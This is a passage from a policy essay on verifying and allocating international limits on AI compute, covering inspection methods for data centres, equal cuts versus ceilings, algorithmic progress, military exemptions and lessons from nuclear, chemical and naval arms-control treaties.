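Even when inspectors know where a chip is, they have to find out whether it is being used to answer customers' questions or to train a forbidden model. Every operation takes energy, so inspectors could estimate how much computation a building does from a power meter that they control and the owner can't alter. The estimate would be rough, because the energy per operation varies with the number format, the data and the chip's voltage. A cheater can do the declared work in the way that takes the least energy, let inspectors assume that it took more, and use the difference for secret work.

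Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured how much work this trick could hide on Nvidia's A100, an older AI chip. In the worst case, a power meter alone can't rule out hidden work equal to 116% of what the chip could do at full speed in the declared number format. The figure can exceed 100% because the hidden work may use a faster format. This is a cautious upper bound, but they also found a way to hide at least 41% without changing the total energy used. With the strictest extra conditions, including letting inspectors repeat the declared work under the same operating conditions, the bound falls to 5.9%.

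That is a big improvement, but a small share of a large site is still a lot of compute. Hidden work using the same 5.9% of a site with 100,000 H100s could reach 10^24 FLOP in about two days. At a site with 1,000 H100s, it would take more than six months.

To repeat declared work, inspectors need a detailed log from the owner, including the data, the settings and regular snapshots of the model's weights. They pick a random stretch of training, rerun it from its starting snapshot on chips they trust, and check whether the result is close to the next snapshot. Repeating 1% of the stretches takes roughly 1% of the original compute. This catches an owner who lies about how a declared model was trained, though researchers have found ways to fake parts of a log and are still developing tests to detect the fakes.

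Checking the log doesn't catch work that the owner left out of it. To find that work, inspectors add up all the declared work and compare the total with what the chips could have done. This is complicated because chips often repeat operations to save memory. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a run declared at 10^25 FLOP that really used 1.5 × 10^25. An owner could blame repetition for compute that had gone into a secret model. An owner could also present one long run as several short ones, so inspectors would want each run to start from random weights that they can reproduce.

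Another approach is to make large training runs impractical. Inspectors could have the chips arranged in groups of, say, 128, with fast links inside each group and very slow ones between groups. A group could still answer questions, because it sends out only text, which takes less than a megabyte per second even at 100,000 tokens per second. But to train the 100-billion-weight model together, the groups would have to exchange 200 gigabytes each time they combined their changes. Each exchange would take 27 minutes over a one-gigabit-per-second link, whereas ordinary training combines changes every few seconds.

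Limiting the speed of connections between groups of chips is one of the more attractive options because inspectors can check cables and switches without seeing any code. But training methods that let distant sites combine their changes less often would also weaken it. A single group of 128 chips could reach 10^24 FLOP in about seven and a half months, so the groups would have to be much smaller to enforce MIRI's limit. Reinforcement learning is also a problem because much of its compute goes into generating text, which can be sent over a slow link.

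### Turning the power off

All these problems come from trying to allow some work and forbid the rest. If a data centre has no power, its chips can't train anything. Inspectors can verify that the power is off by checking the main supply, the backup generators and any batteries, without seeing any models, logs or code. Thermal images can confirm that the building has cooled down.

The energy trick that defeats a power meter on a working site hardly matters when the site is shut down. Suppose a site normally draws 150 MW and the meter now reads 1 MW. At 700 watts per chip, the usual draw of an H100, 1 MW could run at most about 1,400 of them, even if it powered nothing else. If the meter reads zero and the site has no other power supply, no chips are running. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore treat a complete shutdown as the reliable last resort when other checks leave doubts, provided that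 the chips are in buildings inspectors already know about.

Cutting a building's power does the most harm where AI chips share the building with other computing, because it could also take down payroll systems, hospital records and websites. Scher and Thiergart cite a 2024 estimate that more than 80% of data-centre electricity went to work other than AI. The operator could instead unplug only the AI servers while inspectors watched through cameras or in person. Taking the chips out of their racks and stacking them on a table would be the clearest proof that they were off.

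But once the rest of the building is running, its electricity use can hide some of the power drawn by secret AI chips. If the other machines draw 10 MW and inspectors can predict this only to within 5%, the uncertainty is half a megawatt, enough to power about 400 AI chips. Those chips could perform 10^24 FLOP in ten weeks. Governments that want a usable off switch would do well to keep AI chips in separate buildings, or at least on separate power supplies, before they need the switch.

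### How soon could inspectors start?

Scher and Thiergart rated the technical feasibility of each method and estimated how long it would take to design and put in place:

| Method | Feasibility | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Registry of chips and owners | High | Under 1 year |
| Inspection of chip factories | High | Under 1 year |
| Visual and infrared satellite images | High | Under 1 year |
| Whistleblower programmes and interviews | High | Under 1 year |
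| Slow links between groups of chips | High | 1–2 years |
| Location checks by reply time | High | 2–4 years |
| Repeating samples of declared training | Medium | 1–5 years |
| A data centre that both sides trust | Medium | 1–6 years |

These quick estimates from November 2024 assume political urgency like that after the attacks of 11 September 2001. They measure whether a method can be built, not whether it would catch a clever cheater. Satellites score well because they already exist, even though they would miss most small sites.

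Harack and colleagues judge that states couldn't verify rules on data-centre computing today, but could after five years of serious effort. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, Amodo, a developer of verification tools, describes tools that are still being built and asks companies and governments which claims they most need to check.

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) argues that the United States and China could start now by placing inspectors inside each other's leading AI companies, with access to the buildings, staff, code, internal messages and records of chip activity. The companies already keep most of these records for their own use. Inspectors could use AI systems to search them, question employees about anything suspicious, and enforce rules that can't be enforced by counting chips, such as a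 ban on AI systems doing AI research by themselves.

The two positions are closer than they seem, because they differ mainly on how much secrecy to keep. Harack and colleagues want checks that preserve secrets, and those need new equipment. AI Frontiers would give up most of the secrecy, so people could do the checking now. That would probably be enough to supervise a company that both governments know about. It is less convincing for a secret state laboratory, where AI Frontiers relies on chipmakers' sales records, satellite images and electricity use, which leave the same million chips unaccounted for.

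### Inspection and secrets

An inspector who can read everything can also steal a company's model weights, which may have cost billions of dollars to produce, or learn a training method and take it home without copying a file. Governments have similar worries about data centres that handle intelligence, and worry even more about military sites. The more a state reveals to prove that it is complying, the less safe it may feel. Harack and colleagues call this the trade-off between transparency and security.

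AI Frontiers replies that companies are already losing their secrets. Employees change jobs, publish papers and discuss discoveries in company chat rooms, and foreign spies can bribe staff or break into networks. This is true of many companies, but it doesn't mean inspection would do little further harm. An inspector would have permission to look at files that a spy has to find and get out unnoticed. The agreement would also take away companies' option of improving their security.

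Inspectors can expose less sensitive information by collecting less data. They can point cameras at the server racks and away from the screens, and set meters to report one number a day. Nuclear inspectors have long worked with escorts from the host country, and AI inspectors could do the same. These measures work best for counting chips and confirming that they are off. They don't help much when inspectors have to repeat a training run, because that requires the data and the weights.

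Harack and colleagues propose checking training records in a data centre that both sides have examined and both guard. The owner would bring in an encrypted log, the machines would repeat a sample of the training, and only a short answer would leave the building, perhaps just "matches" or "doesn't match". The owner could check that nothing else went out, while the inspectors could check that nobody had altered the test. Both sides would still have to trust the chips inside, and they might suspect hidden weaknesses, as they might with a jointly designed off switch. Scher and Thiergart warn that building enough confidence in the hardware might take years of joint work.

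## Would equal limits slow every country equally?

Even if inspectors could find every chip, governments would still have to agree on how many each country may keep running. Equal percentage cuts, equal ceilings and limits that preserve the current gap in capability all sound fair, but each would require a different treaty.

### Equal cuts and equal ceilings

Suppose the world has 100 units of compute. Country A has 75, country B has 15, and ten smaller countries have one each.

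| | Before | After a 90% cut | With a ceiling of 10 per country |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 75 | 7.5 | 10 |
| B | 15 | 1.5 | 10 |
| Ten smaller countries together | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| World | 100 | 10 | 30 |

The percentage cut keeps A's fivefold lead over B, so B would object. It would also leave each small country with only a tenth of a unit. The ceiling removes A's lead and takes nothing from the small countries, but A would object that it also has to give up 65 of the 70 units cut worldwide.

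The ceiling also slows the world less. Total compute falls by 70% at first, but each small country would then be allowed to build up to 10 units. If they all did, the world would have 120 units, more than before the treaty, and A's companies could pay for the new data centres and rent the chips. To cut the total by 90%, the treaty would have to set the ceiling at 0.83 units, which would remove 99% of A's compute and 17% of a small country's. Negotiators could settle on a ratio in between, as the naval powers did with tonnage in the 1920s, but no formula makes one ratio fairer than the others.

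Neither rule is sure to keep the capability gap unchanged. After equal cuts, A might pull ahead because it can run more experiments, or B might catch up by copying A's discoveries. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026), published by the research organisation Forethought, describes a way to target the gap directly. The United States would cap the compute its labs use for research and keep deploying AI as usual. Parrack puts the American compute advantage over China at nine to one. If China used half its compute for research, the United States could match that amount and have 17 times as much as China left for everything else, because (9 − 0.5)/0.5 = 17. China would be unlikely to consider that equal, and inspectors would have to distinguish research from ordinary use.

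### Who has the chips now?

The United States has received 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 and China about 10%, including chips China makes itself, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. The estimates rely on customs records, which are useful because nearly all advanced AI chips pass through Taiwan for packaging (何, 2026, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*). The American share of new compute rose to 78% in the first half of 2026.

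The invented world is closer to Epoch AI's May 2025 estimate that about three-quarters of the performance of the world's large chip clusters was in the United States and 15% was in China. The two estimates count different things, so the difference between them doesn't mean that China's share fell by a third.

With the newer shares, a 90% cut leaves the United States with 7.2 units of compute and China with one. A ceiling of 10 units removes 86% of American compute and none of China's, because China has only 10 units. American negotiators would see such a ceiling as slowing only their own country.

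The unit used to set the limit also matters. China has about 18% of the world's AI chips but only 10% of the computing power, because many of its chips are weaker models. A ceiling on the number of chips would therefore allow China less computing power than the United States. Counting in H100-equivalents, which measure raw computing power, solves this but leaves a loophole. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* reports that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. If these trends continued, an owner who kept replacing old chips under a fixed ceiling on raw computing power could run about 1.8 times as many agents each year as the year before.

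A percentage cut needs an agreed starting figure, and smuggling makes China's hard to establish. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China through 2025, roughly a third of the country's compute. If China hid all of these and declared only the other 6.7 of its 10 units, a 90% cut would leave it with 0.67 declared units and 3.3 hidden ones, or about four in total. The American advantage would shrink from 7.2:1 to 1.8:1, even though the treaty set the same percentage cut for both countries.

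### How much time does a cut buy?

If world compute grows by a factor of g each year, cutting it to 1/k of the total returns it to its level ln k / ln g years earlier. At 2.5-fold annual growth, a 90% cut takes the world back about 2.5 years and a 99% cut about five. That growth rate is for the computing power of chips sold each quarter. The total stock has grown faster over a longer period, about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. At that rate, the same cuts take the world back only 1.9 and 3.9 years.

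The leading AI companies might lose less than that. Epoch AI pointed out in May that these companies don't use most of the world's AI compute. Suppose they used 30% of it and, after a 90% cut, outbid everybody else for what was left. They would have a third of their former compute instead of a tenth, and the cut would take them back only 1.2 years. Most of the loss would fall on other users.

Equal percentage cuts can have very unequal effects once one country has too few chips left for a useful cluster. A 90% cut may not be deep enough to prevent large training runs. If governments had applied it to the 20 million H100-equivalents that existed in May, the United States would have kept about 1.4 million and China 200,000. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that national totals matter less than whether a country can concentrate enough chips for one leading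 lab. Its example of a leading American run used about 100,000 chips, so China could have matched that run with half of its remaining chips. After a 99% cut, the United States would have kept 144,000 and could have completed a 10^26 FLOP run in about three weeks, while China, with 20,000, would have needed nearly five months.

### Better methods make up for lost chips

A cut returns the world to an earlier amount of hardware, but everyone keeps the training methods they have learned since. Researchers account for both with effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. If a new method reaches the same capability with a third of the compute, efficiency has tripled.

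If efficiency triples every year, it makes up for a tenfold cut in compute in about 2.1 years (ln 10 / ln 3) and for a hundredfold cut in about 4.2 years. Even so, after 2.1 years the tenfold cut would have left effective compute at its starting level, whereas without the cut it would have grown 68-fold.

The traditional estimate is that algorithmic efficiency triples each year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a post from February 2026, collects three similar figures. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute needed for a given performance halves every eight months. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guesses that efficiency improves about fourfold a year, and a study of model prices found an improvement of about threefold. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which puts the results of many tests on a single scale, finds somewhat faster progress that is broadly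 consistent with earlier work.

The best current guess is higher, at around tenfold a year. It comes from Anson Ho in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, also from February, and counts all training, including the training that follows pretraining. Ho's 80% interval runs from 2 to 50. The error bars in the studies Ho collected run from 1.1 to 300, because companies often don't disclose their compute use and models soon reach top marks on the tests. At tenfold a year, better methods would cancel a 90% cut in one year and a 99% cut in two. Buterin wanted a pause of one to two years, so on this estimate the smaller cut might wear off before the pause ended.

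### Do better methods need compute?

Those times assume that researchers would find new methods just as quickly with far fewer chips. They probably wouldn't, because they need chips to test their ideas. Discussing that year's efficient Chinese models, CNAS (2025) argues that the country with the most compute can also run the most experiments.

Parrack offers a number. A leading American lab has about 3.5 times as much compute as a Chinese counterpart, and Parrack estimates that this makes its research about 1.9 times as fast when both have equally capable models. Since 1.9 is close to the square root of 3.5, a rough rule is that research speed grows with the square root of compute. Applied to much bigger changes than Parrack was considering, the rule implies that a 90% cut slows research 3.2-fold and a 99% cut slows it tenfold. The table shows how many years better methods would then take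 to make up for each cut:

| Efficiency gain per year before the cut | 90% cut, research at full speed | 90% cut, research slowed | 99% cut, research at full speed | 99% cut, research slowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 3.3 | 10.5 | 6.6 | 66 |
| 3× | 2.1 | 6.6 | 4.2 | 42 |
| 10× | 1.0 | 3.2 | 2.0 | 20 |
| 50× | 0.6 | 1.9 | 1.2 | 12 |

The figures probably overstate how much research would slow, because labs would move chips from serving customers to running experiments and could try many ideas on small models. But if the rule is even roughly right, a 90% cut causes a longer delay than a two-year pause at most plausible rates of progress.

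Some methods also help more in large training runs than in small ones. In experiments Ho describes, the transformer matched the performance of an older design, the LSTM, with 6.3 times less compute at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times less at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. If today's methods behave this way, a country forced back to smaller runs loses some of the efficiency it already had. But these experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, a tiny fraction of the compute needed to train a frontier model.

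The same question arises in research on whether AI could speed up its own development. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) considered whether AI systems that do AI research could start a runaway feedback loop without any extra chips. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts that some methods help only at scale, but expects this to slow progress only slightly. Davidson argues that companies probably measure their progress every few months, when the size of their training runs has barely changed, so growth in compute doesn't inflate the measurements much. This is a guess about what companies do, and Davidson asks them to publish the data that would settle it. The argument is also about compute that stays level, while a treaty might remove 90% of it.

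Ho thinks most of the measured gains may come from better data rather than better algorithms. One way to get better data is distillation, which trains a new model on the outputs of a stronger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the stronger model's capabilities with about 3% of the training compute. A limit on large training runs would have little effect on this kind of progress. A switch that stopped the chips would interfere with it more, because the stronger model has to run to produce the outputs.

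### Advantages a hardware limit leaves in place

Because of distillation, the models a country already has could matter as much as its chips. MIRI's draft treaty would let owners keep using existing models, so a company that finished a large training run the week before the treaty began would have an advantage nobody else could legally reproduce. If governments knew the start date in advance, they would hurry to finish as many runs as possible.

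Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, make that advantage more widely available. They are already capable enough to worry about. Bogaart and colleagues report that in a test by Epoch AI, the open-weight model GLM 5.3 broke into six recent versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each. It worked out the attacks from security fixes that hadn't yet reached users. A pause would make such models slower and more expensive to run at scale, but a determined group could still run them on a few surviving chips.

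Skilled researchers are also unevenly spread. Dan Wang writes in *America and China* (Freedom Frequency, Hoover Institution) that many Chinese researchers work in the United States because of higher salaries, talented colleagues and much greater access to compute. Equal ceilings would remove the US advantage in compute, and some researchers might go home. Equal percentage cuts would preserve that advantage, though everyone would have less compute.

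AI systems now do some AI research. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* describes one sign of this in the project behind OpenAI's coding tool, Codex. The share of working days on which contributors added code that would normally take very high effort rose from about 2% to about 8% in a year. A country with the best research model gets more from each chip it has left, so two countries with the same number of chips may not progress at the same rate. The benefit of adding more copies of the model is limited by the need to divide the work and combine the results.

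The American economy depends more on AI than China's does, so American companies would lose more money from the same percentage cut. Near-daily AI use has more than doubled, according to Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, and China's six leading AI companies earn only about a tenth of the AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic combined. American users might still get better service, because the United States would have seven times as much compute left as China. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) points out that China already has trouble deploying AI widely because it lacks chips. A further cut would force it to choose between supplying its one or two best labs and supplying everyone else.

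### Would a freeze protect the leader or help its rivals?

Some critics of a freeze say it locks in whoever is ahead, while others say it lets followers catch up. Either can be right, depending on what the treaty limits and how easily methods leak.

A treaty that cuts every country's chips by the same percentage would preserve the leader's lead if companies keep their methods secret and progress depends on a country's own experiments. CNAS expects compute to give the leader a self-reinforcing advantage, as better models and more experiments lead to still better models. An equal percentage cut would slow this cycle without ending it. For at least some years, China would also struggle to close the gap with chips from its own factories. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps around 1% by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory.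 A Chinese government unwilling to accept permanent second place would have good reason to refuse such a treaty.

Followers catch up if the treaty sets the same ceiling for everyone and copying is easy. If the ceiling is on training runs, the leader reaches it first and has to stop, while the follower keeps improving until it reaches it too. If the follower can also learn from the leader's published papers, stolen files or public chatbot, it avoids most of the work of discovery. Distillation could get around even a very low limit. If DistilBERT's ratio applied to modern models, which is uncertain, a follower could copy most of the skill of a 3 × 10^25 FLOP model with 9 × 10^23 FLOP, just under the level at which MIRI's draft bans training.

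Estimates of how quickly a lab can catch up by copying vary widely. Wang says American labs lead Chinese ones by six to nine months. If an American lab has 3.5 times as much compute and the Chinese lab closes the gap purely through better efficiency, that lead implies efficiency gains of between 5- and 12-fold a year. This is close to Ho's best guess, though the calculation ignores everything except compute. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* suggests a much faster rate for matching a capability another lab has already reached, with the compute required halving every two months. One reader replied that 60 was too high, partly because the data measure performance on tests, but that the usual figure of three was too low for catching up. A follower that improved tenfold a year could make up for a 3.5-fold disadvantage in six and a half months, well within a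 one-year pause. To stay ahead, the leader would have to keep improving or keep its methods secret.

This is why Parrack thinks the American lead in research can't be relied on unless the labs improve their security, which a pause would give them time to do. Anthropic also worries about Chinese labs catching up, and describes a future in which they do because the United States fails to close loopholes in its export controls or to stop the distillation of American models. It supports talks with China on safety but thinks they are most likely to succeed if the United States keeps its compute advantage. That may be true, but the larger the advantage, the more an equal percentage cut looks to China like a way of preserving that advantage.

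Buterin objects to plans that begin with American dominance, such as the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner's proposal that the United States race to a decisive lead and then force China to accept a limit on its machines. If there must be limits, Buterin would rather "limit everyone on an equal footing", but his essay doesn't choose between equal cuts and equal ceilings. Under his switch, each country's remaining computing power would depend on how many older chips it owned. The United States would probably lose slightly more than China, provided that Chinese manufacturers fitted the component too, because it has received a larger share of the newest chips than of all chips supplied since 2022.

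### Chips stored during a pause

If factories keep making chips that nobody is allowed to run, a pause could end with a sudden jump in AI, a problem often called overhang. Suppose a 90% cut in running compute lasts two years while chip production continues as before. The world's chip stock grows from 100 units to 625, but only 10 are running. When the pause ends, running compute rises more than 60-fold at once.

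Even after the jump, AI could still be behind where it would have been without a pause. Without one, the world would have had the same 625 units by then, and with efficiency tripling every year, its effective compute would have grown 56-fold. If the square-root rule holds, efficiency only doubles during the pause, and effective compute ends up 12.5 times its original level. But the world would have to absorb that change in days instead of two years. Methods that work only in large training runs would add to the disruption, because researchers would be trying them for the first time.

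The jump could also be uneven. If the United States received 78% of the new chips and China 10%, the United States would restart with about 480 units and China with about 60, a slightly wider gap than before. A country that had secretly bought more than its share could move ahead in a week.

Companies might not buy chips they can't use, especially if nobody knows when the pause will end. If production stopped entirely, the stock would still be 100 units when the pause ended, and the restart would be much milder. A known end date would make a pause easier to accept, but it would also encourage companies to store chips for the restart. A treaty could limit production as well as use, as MIRI's draft allows, or raise the limit on use a little each month. But a production limit would also affect countries unevenly, because it protects those that already have plenty of chips.

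Buterin calls his scheme a stopgap because he estimates that laptops trail supercomputers by about five years. That seems about right for running models, though the lag may be shorter. The cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023, according to *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman 2026). At that rate, the cost would fall by a factor of about 370,000 over five years, from $1,000 for a task to less than a cent. The falling price is some evidence that the model would fit in a laptop's memory, but doesn't guarantee it.

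Training is harder to move to laptops. A cluster of 100,000 H100s has roughly a million times the computing power of a very good laptop. Better methods alone would close that gap in six years if they improved tenfold a year, which is Ho's rate, or in nearly 13 years if they improved threefold a year. A pause that slowed research would postpone both dates. The laptops wouldn't help every country equally either. An open-weight model could spread to laptops everywhere within days, while a secret one would run only on machines its owner chose.

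## Could militaries and major powers exempt themselves?

Equal percentage cuts in compute would do little to slow countries evenly if the strongest states could exempt their militaries. Buterin's all-or-nothing licence is meant to prevent this. He considers militaries the most likely source of a disaster with superintelligent AI and expects safety laws to exempt them by default.

### Are armies the likeliest source of a disaster?

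Buterin's evidence is mostly about how armies behave. He cites half a century of biosecurity, in which militaries were willing to do frightening things and easily made mistakes, and the rapid advance of military AI in Ukraine and Gaza. Armies may be willing to take risks, but at the end of 2026 private companies seem much closer to building superintelligence. They train the strongest publicly known models, and the break-in at Hugging Face began in a company's own test. *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (Shaw, Herzog and Potter, 2026) describes the leading laboratories as powerful actors that can alter global security faster than governments can design rules.

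Buterin expects a military exemption to also cover companies that cooperate closely with the military, which strengthens his case. If governments stopped all civilian training but allowed defence work, a developer with a defence contract would have the only legal way to train a larger model, and chips and engineers would move to it. Even a small exemption would be enough. If the United States has 72% of the world's 20 million H100-equivalents and sets aside 2% of its share for defence, those 288,000 chips could complete a 10^26 FLOP training run in about ten days. So even if companies are the more likely source of a disaster today, a pause that exempted militaries would probably change that.

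### What the law exempts today

The European Union's AI Act sets rules for AI systems sold or used in the Union. *Article 2* excludes systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whatever type of entity does the work. A private contractor therefore gets the same exemption as an army, as Buterin predicted. The Union amended the Act in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* but kept this exclusion.

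The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the EU, excluded defence outright from its 2024 AI convention: "Matters relating to national defence do not fall within the scope of this Convention." Another clause lets members exempt AI activities that protect their national security, provided those activities comply with international law.

These exclusions are weaker evidence than they look, because neither organisation was free to regulate armies. *Recital 24* of the AI Act justifies the exclusion partly by citing the EU treaty article that leaves national security to the member states. The European Commission (2025) traces the convention's defence exclusion to the Council of Europe's Statute. The American kill switch bill doesn't mention the armed forces, but it has a similar gap because it covers only operators that sell access to outsiders.

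Buterin is therefore right about the default in ordinary safety law. But arms-control treaties exist to bind armies, so they are a better guide to what strong states will accept.

### The Baruch Plan and the veto

In June 1946, when the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, its delegate Bernard Baruch offered to give them up. His speech, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), proposed an international authority that would own or manage all dangerous atomic activities and license and inspect the rest. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had once the controls worked and penalties were in place.

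The planners wanted international management because they didn't trust inspections of nationally owned plants. According to the IAEA, they proposed keeping out of national hands any plant that a government could easily convert to weapons production. Baruch pointed out that this would simplify inspection, since any such plant outside the authority's control would be an obvious violation. The same reasoning would apply to AI if a joint body ran all the large clusters. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* finds that an international monopoly of this kind would need less invasive monitoring but might reduce national sovereignty.

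The public dispute was about punishment. Any permanent member of the UN Security Council could veto penalties, including penalties against itself, and Baruch insisted that "There must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements". The Soviet Union wanted to keep the veto. Its plan required countries to destroy all atomic bombs within three months and left penalties to each country's domestic law. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, the Soviets reasoned that the talks could be fair only if abolition came before any international authority.

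Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, think the veto was probably strategically worthless, because the only real sanction against a great power was the threat of war. They also think the order of the plan's steps gave the United States what they call a hidden veto. The plan began with a survey of Soviet resources, while the United States would give up little in the early stages and could abandon the process partway through.

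In December 1946, the UN's atomic energy commission approved the Baruch Plan by ten votes. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which everyone understood as an effective veto. The American administration had given up hope for the talks by the middle of that year, and the University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* says that Stalin and Molotov did not necessarily believe an agreement was possible or even desirable. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

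Buterin's licence handles the veto problem fairly well because a refusal to sign stops the chips instead of protecting a violator, so a great power that controlled one key holder could not use it to keep its own chips running. The hidden veto is harder to remove. If a treaty made China declare its chips first while the United States kept building, China could repeat the Soviet Union's complaint of 1946.

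### Exempting the strong, or banning a weapon for everyone

The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 settled the problem by dividing states into two classes. The five countries that had exploded a nuclear bomb before 1967 could keep their weapons in return for promising to negotiate disarmament in good faith. Every other member renounced nuclear weapons and had to accept international inspectors, while the five admit inspectors only under voluntary agreements.

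The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has probably prevented many countries from building a bomb. Nine have one today, including India, Israel and Pakistan, which never joined the treaty, and North Korea, which left it. The treaty has done much less to restrain the five nuclear powers it recognizes. The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) finds that the major nuclear powers have made no progress on disarmament in more than 15 years and that some are expanding their arsenals.

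In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes a similar regime for advanced chips, the Secure Chips Agreement, which would build on existing export controls. A chip treaty with two classes of state might get the leading countries to sign. But if it let them keep chips that it denied to others, it would protect their lead and so couldn't slow everyone evenly.

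The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, applies the same rule to every member, including its military. Members declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical weapons and destroyed them while inspectors watched. The United States finished last, in July 2023. Any member can also demand a challenge inspection anywhere on another's territory, and only a three-quarters majority of the executive council can block it. No state has ever demanded one, perhaps because the accused state might accuse it in return, and because it would be embarrassed if inspectors found nothing.

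The Chemical Weapons Convention hasn't stopped every violation. Syria joined in 2013 and kept using chemical weapons. Russia announced in 2017 that it had destroyed its declared stock. In 2018, somebody used a nerve agent in the English city of Salisbury, and Britain blamed Russia.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 also bans a class of weapon for everybody, but it has no inspectors. A member that suspects cheating can complain to the Security Council, where a permanent member can veto action against itself. The Soviet Union helped draft the convention, signed it, and then secretly expanded its germ-weapons programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed bad meat, and a Russian president admitted the truth only in 1992.

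Dodge and Hochberg (2026), who are critics of a chip treaty, argue that China favours international arms control on AI because it intends to cheat and gain an advantage over countries that comply. The Soviet case makes this a reasonable worry about any government, but the worry is a reason to oppose treaties without good checks. If China had agreed to admit inspectors, they might catch it cheating.

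### Ratios and ceilings between rivals

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the battleship tonnage of the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy in the ratio 5:5:3:1.75:1.75. It had no inspectors, and there was little need for them because a battleship takes years to build and its heavy guns and armour make it hard to pass off as a merchant ship. The limits on battleships held for over a decade, although the navies put much of their effort into cruisers, which the treaty limited in size but not in number. Many Japanese officers resented a ratio that held their country to 60% of American or British tonnage. Japan gave notice of withdrawal in December 1934, and the limits ended two years later.

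Washington and Moscow later chose equal ceilings, which suited them because their arsenals were roughly equal. Their last agreement, New START, took effect in 2011 and allowed each side 1,550 deployed long-range warheads. Each could make up to 18 inspections a year at the other's bases, and the two exchanged detailed data about their weapons. Both sides had cut to that limit by 2018. Inspections stopped during the pandemic and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023.

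New START expired on 5 February 2026. According to Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026), Moscow had offered to keep observing the treaty's main limits, but Washington wanted a better agreement that included China. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months, but found little agreement about what might replace the treaty.

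The presidents of China, Russia and the United States met in Shenzhen on 19 November and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but set no limits or timetable. Renshaw and Hunnicutt (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* that China has long resisted formal nuclear talks because its arsenal is far smaller than the American and Russian arsenals. China also has far less AI compute than the United States, so it could give the same reason for refusing to discuss chips.

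### Why some limits held

In the agreements that worked, each strong state could see that its rivals were giving up the same kind of weapon. Spies and naval attachés could recognise a battleship from outside the shipyard, but counting warheads required inspectors on the base. The strong states also kept enough weapons to feel safe. The United States and Russia still had nuclear weapons after they destroyed their chemical ones, and 1,550 warheads are plenty to deter an attack.

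AI is harder on both counts. A military cluster can look exactly like a bank's, and an inspector who finds out what it computes may learn about weapons and intelligence work unrelated to the treaty. Talks on anti-satellite weapons in the late 1970s and 1980s failed for the same two reasons. Soviet negotiators wanted to ban the American Space Shuttle as a weapon, the Americans refused, and neither side would accept the inspections that might have settled what each spacecraft could do.

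If a treaty exempts military use, somebody has to decide which uses are military. A limit on all AI chips avoids some of this trouble, since inspectors can count chips without asking whether an army or a bank uses them. This is a good practical argument for Buterin's refusal to allow exemptions.

It is also unclear how much AI would be enough for a military. Zaidi and Dafoe note that a country gains little from more nuclear weapons once it can reliably strike back after an attack, whereas AI's strategic value has no obvious plateau. A military that accepts a limit on warheads may therefore still object to any limit on chips.

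### Four ways to keep chips outside the switch

An army that wanted to ignore the switch could have its own chips made without the component. About 60 chips of the H100's size fit on one silicon wafer, so 100,000 of them need only some 1,700 wafers, less than a week's work for a large factory. To guard against this, American and Chinese inspectors could jointly supervise every plant that can make such chips, including each other's. Scher (2025) speculatively estimated in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* that about three factories made all the main processor dies for AI chips. Three sites would be easy to watch, though there will be more as China builds its own industry. Inspectors could count wafers and finished chips without seeing the manufacturing recipe, but each government would still have to let a rival's inspectors into some of its most sensitive factories.

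The army could also store older chips that never had the component. Inspectors would compare each state's declaration with the manufacturers' sales records, then have the old chips scrapped or sealed. This brings back the problem of 1946, because neither side wants to reveal its stock first. Each could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of its complete list, a short number that would reveal nothing about the list but would no longer match if the list were changed. The two sides would then take turns choosing entries for the other to disclose and show to inspectors. A false entry would risk being caught, but the method can't find chips left off the list, so inspectors would still need the sales records.

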